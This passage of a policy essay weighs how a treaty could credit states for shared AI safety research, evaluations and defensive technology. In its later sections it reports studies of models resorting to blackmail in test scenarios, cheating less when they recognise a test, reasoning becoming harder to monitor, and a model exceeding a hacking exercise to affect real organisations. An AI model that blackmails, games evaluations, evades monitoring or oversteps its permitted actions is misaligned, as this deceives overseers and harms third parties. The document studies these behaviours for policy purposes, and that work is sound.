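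Releasing model weights openly comes closer to the strict rule. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and nobody can recall the copies. If developers in all three countries can build a model with the same dangerous abilities, bans on release in A and B achieve little once C permits release. Persuading C to adopt a ban would be very valuable if C were the only country without one, but worth almost nothing if a developer in a fourth country were about to publish an equivalent model.

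Leaving out debits is easier to defend here, because a second public model adds little danger if it is no more capable than the first. But a treaty should not waive debits in advance, because every developer could then claim that someone else was about to release a similar model, and a more capable model would create new danger.

In these cases, helping the least safe country is the most useful contribution, but the history of disease eradication suggests that states may not provide enough help unprompted. An infectious disease disappears only when every country has immunised enough of its people. One case of polio leads to about six others in a population without immunity, so the threshold is 1 − 1/6, or about 83% in each country. In *Global Disease Eradication*, the economist Scott Barrett finds that eradication can fail even when it would benefit the world far more than it costs. As other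 countries eliminate the disease, fewer infections arrive from abroad, so the last country has less reason to eliminate it too.

Smallpox eradication succeeded, but only narrowly. In Barrett's chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the estimated benefit to the United States alone is $150 million a year, while international assistance for the campaign totaled about $98 million. Yet donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years, according to a figure Barrett takes from the campaign's director. If rich countries were so slow to pay for something that served their own interests this well, a reward for helping the weakest state might help.

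Credit would have to cover help to countries outside the agreement. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume cautions that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for weakest-link goods because these goods require universal participation. An AI agreement that gave credit only for helping its own members could leave out the least safe state, where help matters most.

### One method that everyone can copy

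The best-shot rule suits an alignment method that every developer can copy, provided other states can adopt it safely. Suppose A's method removes 30% of any state's hazard and B's removes 20%. Both correct the same fault, so a developer gains nothing by using them together. Every state adopts A's method, and B's work earns no credit, however much B spent on it. If B later improves its method to remove 35%, every state switches, but B has added only 5 percentage points to the reduction.

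A's credit may also be smaller than it first appears. If A's method were the only one, it would lower the hazards of B and C by 0.45 points in total. But B's method would have lowered them by 0.30 anyway, so A's method adds only 0.15. In the additive case, two tools for different faults could both earn substantial credit. Assessors would therefore have to understand the methods well enough to tell whether they overlap, and the developers of a redundant method would have an incentive to stress its differences.

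Duplicate research is still worth funding before anyone knows which programme will succeed. If each programme independently has a 50% chance of finding a good method, adding a second raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 75%, and adding a third raises it to 87.5%. A treaty that rewarded only the winner would encourage a state to abandon its research once it fell behind, leaving fewer alternatives if the leader failed. A runner-up that succeeds may also be useful. Arce and Sandler point out that both the Salk and the Sabin polio vaccines proved valuable.

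The history of vaccines also indicates that best-shot projects need a reward when no country able to provide them would benefit enough to do so alone. According to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume, Americans developed both polio vaccines for use in the United States, with research funding from an American charity, and countries around the world now use them. The benefit to the United States alone exceeded the cost, so it had enough reason to provide them. No rich country has as strong an interest in vaccines for tropical diseases. In 2000, only 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people.

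AI safety research could develop a similar gap. A state with leading AI companies has good reason to pay for methods that make those companies' systems safer, but less reason to pay for methods that suit the systems people use elsewhere. A credit would be better used to encourage this neglected work.

### Between the extremes

Arce and Sandler write that the strict forms of both rules are "not commonly observed" among global problems. They prefer milder versions, which they call weaker-link and better-shot. In their weaker-link example, two countries get a benefit of 2 when one of them provides one unit of a public good. A second unit raises the benefit to 4 if the other country provides it, but only to 3 if the same country does. In their better-shot example, the first unit brings a benefit of 4, and a second raises the benefit to 7 if the same country provides it and to 6 if the other does.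 Every unit adds some benefit in both examples, but the amount the second unit adds depends on who provides it.

Hirshleifer suggested writing such a rule by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. If every weight is 1, the rule is ordinary addition, and if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, it is the strict weakest-link rule. For hazards, the ranking runs from largest to smallest. With invented weights of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C, A earns about 0.19 points for giving its tool to B and C, compared with 0.45 under addition and zero under the strict rule. The weights also restore debits, so B owes 0.45 points if its hazard rises from 1% to 1.9%.

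A more flexible formula applies to safety levels. Let s_i be the safety of state i on a scale from 0 to 1, n the number of states and S the global level:

S = ((1/n) Σ s_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This is a version of the formula that Cornes and Hartley analyse, with the same weight for every state. The number ρ controls how much the weak states hold back the rest. At ρ = 1, S is the ordinary average, which treats a unit of safety the same wherever it occurs, as addition does. As ρ falls, S moves towards the level of the least safe state, and as ρ rises, it moves towards the level of the safest. (At exactly zero the formula needs a different form.) A small improvement in state i raises S by

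(1/n)(s_i/S)^(ρ−1)

for each unit of improvement. Take three states with safety levels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and let ρ be −1. S is then 0.49, well below the average of 0.6. A unit of improvement is worth 0.10 in the strongest state, 0.22 in the middle one and 0.89 in the weakest, so helping the weakest is worth nine times as much as helping the strongest.

| ρ | Global level S | Value of a unit to the weakest state, relative to the strongest |
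|---|---|---|
| Towards −∞ (weakest link) | 0.30 | Only the weakest counts |
| −3 | 0.41 | 81 |
| −1 | 0.49 | 9 |
| 1 (average) | 0.60 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1/9 |
| Towards +∞ (best shot) | 0.90 | Only the strongest counts |

A ratio of nine would be a very generous exchange rate for the strongest state. Suppose a treaty lets that state give up nine units of its own safety for each unit it provides, and it raises the weakest state from 0.3 to 0.35. The strongest state could then fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and S would drop from 0.49 to 0.44. The ratio of nine holds only for very small changes, because each further loss by the strong state lowers S more and each further gain by the weak state raises S less. To keep S at 0.49, the strong state could go no lower than 0.63. A treaty would have to recalculate the rate as states changed, or set it well below nine from the start.

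The choice of ρ matters even more than the size of the change. Moving from −1 to −3 lowers S by 0.08 but raises the ratio from 9 to 81. Two groups of assessors could therefore agree fairly closely on how safe the world was but disagree greatly on how much credit a state had earned by helping the weakest.

The formula also affects how states respond to one another. Cornes and Hartley show that when ρ is below zero, a rise in the global level makes each state's effort more productive, which may encourage it to do more. Helping the weakest state could then lead other states to improve too. But a low ρ does not guarantee that states will match each other's efforts. Arce and Sandler find that if the benefits of extra effort fall quickly enough, even a weaker-link good leads to free-riding, with one country providing the good and the other nothing.

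### Different exchange rates for different risks

A single agreement may need one exchange rate for accidents, another for theft and another for research that everyone can copy. Suppose A pays for better security at C's data centres, which lowers a thief's chance of success there from 0.5% to 0.35%. An agreement that added up the states' theft risks would give A a credit of 0.15 percentage points. But the thief would have targeted A either way, so the risk of theft is unchanged. If A used the credit for more frontier development, it would add 0.15 points of accident risk with nothing to offset it.

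Using the weakest-link rate for everything would cause the opposite error. A would earn no credit for a tool that prevented accidents in B and C, although accidents there add to the global hazard, so it might not share the tool.

States would also argue for whichever rule favoured them. A would want addition applied to the tools it exports, while B would want the weakest-link rule applied to its own expansion. The parties would do better to choose a rule for each risk before anyone claims a credit, and to apply that rule to both increases and reductions in the risk.

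## Safety research and open alignment tools as contributions

Safety research lowers risk in other countries only if the result is correct, it works on the models developers are building now, developers abroad adopt it, and any capability it adds does not create more danger than the research removes. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a new method is claimed to cut hazards by 30%. It has an 80% chance of being correct and, if correct, a 60% chance of working on current models, and its adopters account for half of the hazard abroad. The expected cut in foreign hazard is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 30%, or 7.2%, about a quarter of the claimed reduction. Experiments from 2026 show how easily a promising method can fail.

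### From a published result to lower risk abroad

A method can pass its test without making a model much safer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas such as the blackmail scenario that Leigh described. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Including more reasoning about ethics and values in the transcripts reduced it to about 3%.

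Even this success was partly misleading. Training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. If a state published a training set of this kind, foreign developers could adopt it, and their models would look safer while remaining about as dangerous. Assessors who relied on the test would then credit the state even though it had barely reduced the risk.

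Training worked better on transcripts in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to think and behave. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this material improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. But when the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour rose to 19%. A developer abroad who copied everything except that step would get little of the benefit.

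Some sensible methods fail for reasons that researchers do not yet understand. At Google DeepMind, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that filtering examples of bad behaviour out of a model's training data often works surprisingly poorly. Developers commonly train one model on responses written by another, called the teacher. Using a different teacher for some small sets of prompts stopped the trained model from resorting to blackmail, but deleting the same prompts did not. A government that released a filtering tool because the idea seemed obviously right could be giving away something that doesn't work.

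Methods that work today may also fail on the next generation of models. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Anthropic then applied the techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but the researchers have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that training on advice conversations carried over to very different situations, while training on imitation test scenarios did not.

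Tools that monitor a model's written reasoning may already be becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Whole research programmes can change direction as well. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, long aimed to understand their mechanisms fully. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as Smith and several colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. These changes make it hard to justify granting credit years in advance for the expected results of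 a long programme, though they don't prove that the older goal was a mistake.

The best recent evidence of transfer comes from research carried out by AI agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents with Claude Opus 4.8 that searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them in runs of about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The strongest methods significantly reduced all ten. They were also effective on a benchmark (a standard test) that the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight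 hours each to develop them for the same benchmarks.

This makes the first two conditions look easier to meet for failures that researchers already know how to measure. It also suggests that such fixes will become cheap, so a treaty that granted credits according to spending could grant far too many for them. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly because an objective score can show whether a fix works. Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors is a harder problem, and success on failures with benchmarks is weak evidence of progress on it.

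A safety method may not work as well for a foreign developer. Kutasov and colleagues developed their methods around Anthropic's training systems, tests and constitution, and they caution that another company's models may respond differently or that undocumented details may matter. A foreign developer must also want to use the method. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, expect future developers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each safety feature, so research that makes a feature cheaper or less harmful to performance should increase its use. Developers will most readily adopt methods that improve their products, but those methods are also the most likely to add dangerous capabilities.

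### When safety work adds capability

Entanglement is the tendency of safety work to raise AI capability or depend on it. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The method can teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. But people also prefer accurate summaries, correct answers and working code, so training on their preferences can make the model generally more capable, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out. A state that shared this method with the world would make foreign systems both better behaved and more powerful, and the effect on global risk would be hard to judge.

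Anomaly detection is easier to separate from capability. It warns an operator when a system encounters an unusual input, such as an image unlike any in its training data, so that the operator or an automatic safeguard can step in. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted how well image-recognition models detected anomalies against how accurately they recognised ordinary images. More accurate models generally detected anomalies better, but some methods improved detection with little change in accuracy. Publishing one of these methods would improve foreign developers' warning systems without making their models much more capable.

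A safety method that adds a little capability can still reduce risk overall. If a method removes 30% of the hazard from every foreign developer, the capability it adds would have to raise their underlying hazard by about 43% to cancel the benefit, because 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. With the expected cut of 7.2% from the earlier example, an increase of about 8% would be enough. The capability gain may also be more reliable than the safety gain. A method that fails to stop deception may still make a model more useful, and developers could adopt it for that reason alone.

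Safety and capability are also entangled because safety research may need capable AI. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers depended on a powerful model, and a state could argue that it must keep developing such models to keep contributing to safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject a similar argument, saying that many neglected safety problems need no further advance in capability and that safety researchers can use the capabilities that others develop anyway. Their answer dates from before AI agents could do this kind of research, so it is weaker now. Still, a state can run agents on an existing model without training a more dangerous one. It should have to show why its safety programme needs the next model before it receives a credit that lets it build that model.

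### Telling safety gains from capability gains

Safety benchmarks are a poor basis for credits if they mainly measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined how common this problem was in *Safetywashing* (2024). They scored 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main pattern of variation in a set of scores, to give each model a single capability score. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' test results.

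The researchers next ranked the models by capability score and by results on each safety benchmark, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
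|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | It resists a type of automatically generated jailbreak | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
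| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help people misuse biology | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability or with the computing power used in training. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A state could therefore fund a larger model, point to its better scores for truthfulness and ethics, and claim a contribution to safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The larger model would probably also contain more knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, as the last row of the table suggests.

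A high correlation between a safety property and capability suggests that the property will improve as models become more capable, even without special research, so a state that works on it adds less than it seems to. The property can still be important. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because a test can be unrelated to both capability and safety. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability and anomaly detection, which lacked well-established benchmarks.

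The exact figures are out of date, since the study used models such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, and the correlations can change. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs may once have measured something distinct from general performance, but that the two had become hard to tell apart by 2024. A treaty that approved a list of safety benchmarks would have to recheck them with each new generation of models.

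The study compared different models, whereas a credit would usually reward a method that changes a model. This difference affects how useful the Brier score is, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts. The score combines calibration error (the gap between confidence and actual accuracy) with a second quantity that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. Comparing the Brier scores of two different models therefore mostly shows which is more accurate, though the score may still be informative when testing two calibration methods on the same model.

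Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a test that fits credits better: researchers should measure and report a method's effects on both its safety goal and general capability. Suppose two methods each raise a model's resistance to jailbreaks by 10 points, but the first also raises its general reasoning score by 8 points, while the second leaves that score unchanged. A report on safety alone would make them look equally good. With both figures, assessors could see that the second method more clearly improves what Hendrycks and Mazeika call the balance between safety and capabilities.

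They also speak of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a treaty should keep the two figures separate rather than use the ratio literally. When the capability gain is close to zero, dividing by it gives an enormous number even if the safety gain is trivial. The ratio also depends on which capability tests are used, and a state seeking credit would have an incentive to choose tests on which its method makes little difference.

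More recent work has adopted part of this approach. Chen and colleagues judged their agents' methods by general capability as well as safety, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports improvements on all ten failures without any loss of capability. This should help adoption, because developers are reluctant to use a fix that makes their models worse. But Hendrycks and Mazeika were concerned about gains in capability, so a state seeking credit would also have to show that its method causes no large gain.

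Even a method that leaves capability unchanged can increase the use of dangerous systems. A company might hold back a powerful model because it often deceives users, then release it once a new method fixes the problem. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that safety advances could make a system more suitable for deployment. The company's release may still be an improvement if the fix is reliable, but if it isn't, the two measurements would not reveal the problem.

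### What rivals can safely share

Rival states have further reasons to be careful about sharing safety research. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint work: it might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. They compare these risks across four areas of technical work and judge verification mechanisms and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

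Verification mechanisms are methods for checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Checking such claims is unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable. Protocols are agreed procedures, for example for reporting incidents or protecting model weights. They mostly record what all sides already know, so the parties need not reveal secrets or give one another access to their systems. Both areas carry some risk, because inspectors might learn about weaknesses in a rival's data centres, and states often try to shape international standards to suit themselves.

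Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A shared computing cluster that runs safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. Joint evaluations can require secret knowledge about weapons or cyber defences. The paper weighs the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits for later research, so it does not show that verification and protocols would improve safety the most.

The easiest contributions to share may have little direct effect on the hazard, which complicates a system of credits. For example, a reliable way to prove how much computing power a training run used does not make the resulting model safer. It is valuable because it makes a treaty enforceable, and a state could fairly ask for credit for providing it if the other parties would otherwise be unable to check compliance. But that benefit depends on the treaty having rules worth enforcing, and it would be hard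 to express as a percentage cut in each country's hazard.

Rivals have shared safeguards for nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent a weapon's unauthorised detonation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. An alignment method would be similarly suitable for sharing if a developer could explain it without disclosing how to build a more capable model. Kutasov and colleagues' finding that advice on ethical dilemmas makes good training material may meet this condition. A method that relies on details of a frontier company's training process would be much harder to share.

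Some knowledge already crosses borders through ordinary research. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and remained so in the later years with complete data. Still, American researchers wrote most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors. These counts measure who works together, not whether a developer in either country used the results.

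### Open tools after release

A published finding can remain useful without further work, but software usually needs maintenance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text that people can read. Its two parts start as copies of the model under study. One describes the model's activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that contain information about what the model is doing.

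Anthropic released the training code and trained versions for popular open models. But each version is built from a particular model, so a developer with a new model would probably have to train a new version, which takes computing power and expertise. If a government released a tool like this and then stopped supporting it, the tool would gradually cover fewer of the systems in use. A yearly credit could depend on whether the state keeps the tool working on new models. The tool also requires access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can apply it to open models but need the developer's cooperation for closed ones.

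Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it helped to uncover cases in which the model appeared to recognise a test without saying so. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, but the audit concerned Anthropic's own model. If a state had funded the work, any reduction in risk would already appear in that state's gross hazard. To earn a credit, the state would have to show that developers abroad had used the tool and fixed problems they would otherwise have missed.

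There is some evidence that governments use publicly funded testing tools from other countries. The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect, a software framework for running tests on AI models, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a similar platform called Moonshot. Bucknall and colleagues record that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used both in a pilot testing exercise. But a pilot does not establish routine use, and testing reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results. Download counts would not establish routine use or reduced risk either, since they would include people who tried the software once and developers who were already testing their models in other ways.

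Open tools can also help people the state doesn't want to help. General software for safety research might speed up work on more capable AI, although Bucknall and colleagues think the added effect may be small because so much other software is available. Alignment methods carry a more specific danger. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on documents about the values their developers intend them to have, before the usual alignment training. Depending on the documents, two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values. The researchers used the method to reduce misbehaviour substantially and published their code. Foreign developers could adapt the method to their own principles, but it might also help someone build a model that reliably pursues harmful aims.

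Fear of sabotage could limit adoption even when a tool is sound. A government may hesitate to install a rival's monitoring software in its leading laboratories, since a hidden flaw could expose secrets or let dangerous behaviour pass unnoticed. For verification software, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the code in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. These precautions would also suit alignment tools, and a state that wants credit when other countries adopt its tools would have good reason to fund them.

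## Shared evaluations and defensive technologies as contributions

An evaluation of an AI system produces information, which lowers risk only if someone acts on it. The system must be dangerous in the first place, the evaluation must detect the danger, and the developer must then correct or withhold the system. With invented probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 for these steps, the share of evaluated systems that are dangerous, caught and corrected is

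0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06

or 6%. Out of 100 systems, 20 are dangerous, evaluators catch 12 and developers correct 6. The other 14 go into use, 8 because the evaluators missed the danger and 6 because the developers did nothing about it.

A state that runs evaluations controls only part of this chain. If developers ignore every warning, the state's contribution is zero, however good its tests are. Raising the chance of a response from 0.5 to 0.75 would do as much good as raising the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.9, since developers would correct 9 systems in either case. But a public institute can improve its own tests more easily than it can make a foreign company respond to them.

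An evaluation can even make the world less safe. Suppose each dangerous system would add one unit of hazard if nobody tested it. Correcting 6 systems removes 6 units. The 8 dangerous systems that pass may become more dangerous because of their good results, since a developer may drop other safeguards or a customer may give the system more authority. If each becomes twice as dangerous, they add 8 units, and the state's contribution is −2. In general, let d be the probability of detection, r the probability of a response, and a the proportional rise in the danger of a system that wrongly passes. The evaluation reduces risk only if

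d × r > (1 − d) × a

When d is 0.6 and r is 0.5, the evaluation does harm if a exceeds 0.75. If d is only 0.3, that threshold falls to about 0.21, so a weak test is dangerous even when people rely on it only a little.

### Joint tests by national institutes

The main example of shared evaluation between governments is the network of AI safety institutes, which began in 2024 and now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists ten members, including the United States and the European Union but not China. The new name reflects a narrower purpose. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network now concentrates on the science behind evaluation.

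Its members had run three joint exercises by July 2025. One examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

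These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and AISI describes the third as a step towards common best practices for testing agents. They would therefore reduce risk mainly by helping later evaluators detect more dangers. If better methods raised the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.7, developers would correct 7 of every 100 systems instead of 6. The network could claim credit for the one extra correction per 100 systems wherever an institute or company adopted the methods, and its members would have to divide that credit among themselves.

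The United States matters most to the network because it hosts so many of the leading developers, but its commitment is uncertain. AISI does not list it among the participants in the third exercise. The US testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted network members in San Diego in December 2025. Two months later, NIST (2026), the standards agency that includes CAISI, said the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026), which limits what other countries can learn from its tests.

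The American government's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Companies may cooperate fully, but a treaty could not assume that they will take part or fix any problems found in testing.

### Whether developers act on the results

Britain has the best evidence that developers respond to a public institute. The UK government says that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their models' safeguards. It also reports that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next. The government calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, although every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way. Many of the companies involved are American, so much of the benefit would count as a contribution abroad. But this is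 a government's account of its own institute, and the companies had their own reasons to improve their safeguards, so Britain could not fairly claim credit for the whole improvement.

Reviews by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their developers, show that even a favourable result may provide little reassurance. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, that is, through pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods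 would detect a higher risk.

A low estimate of this kind may not hold for the next model. If a state earned credit for such a review, the credit should lapse when the developer builds a much more capable model, because the main reason for the estimate would no longer apply.

The review also had limits that a treaty would need to account for. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Foreign governments with only the public version would have had a more favourable view of that monitoring.

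METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate because a thorough evaluation of a frontier laboratory can reveal how to build a better model, but it means the most informative results may be the hardest to share. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

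Sometimes a developer responds to a review only by revising its report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A more accurate report is useful to regulators and other states, but it makes the model safer only if the company or someone else then changes how people build or use it.

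Evaluators have proposed conditions that could help the parties to a treaty decide which evaluations to trust. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside experts working within AI companies. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree. A system of credits could conflict with the condition on payment. A national institute would not be independent in this sense if its government earned a higher limit on frontier development whenever the institute found a model safe.

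### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators are finding it harder to know whether a model behaves the same way outside a test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked several properties that let monitors catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and found that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's summary for general readers, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), stresses that oversight matters more because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

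One difficulty is that models suspect they are being tested. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was under evaluation, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

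Suspicion alone does not invalidate a test, because a model may behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates the question of whether a model suspects a test from whether that suspicion changes its behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

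*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), also on LessWrong, reports a small experiment that gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting way to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and the researcher describes it as very tentative.

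Even so, a change of this size would matter to an evaluator. Suppose an institute runs a test ten times and flags the model if it cheats at least once. If the model cheats in 34% of runs, the institute has a 98% chance of flagging it. At 7%, the chance is only 52%, so the model would pass almost half the time despite being just as likely to cheat in ordinary use as before. A state that developed tests that models could not recognise would therefore make a real contribution, while one that ran more of the old tests might increase false reassurance.

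Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's usual safeguards against hacking off and with real internet access, to mirror the tools an attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. It resumed most testing by October, after restricting internet access and introducing live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A treaty that credits a state for the dangers its evaluators find should also count any risks from the tests themselves.

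### What defensive technology protects against

Defensive technology reduces the damage that AI can do after someone misuses it or it escapes control. It does little to make an AI system follow its developers' intentions, so it helps more against misuse than against loss of control. A patched network is harder to break into, both for criminals and for an AI agent acting on its own. But an uncontrolled system that is very good at finding weaknesses could look for another way in, or might already have legitimate access.

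A treaty would need to estimate the two effects separately. In the earlier examples, states B and C have a combined hazard of 1.5% a year. Suppose 0.9 percentage points of this come from misuse and 0.6 from loss of control, and that A gives both states a defence that prevents a third of the catastrophes from misuse and 5% of those from loss of control. A's contribution is 0.30 + 0.03, or 0.33 points. Applying one third to the whole hazard would credit A with 0.50 points, about 50% more than it deserves. Because gross hazard is a probability of catastrophe, a defence that prevents many ordinary crimes but no catastrophes would earn no credit.

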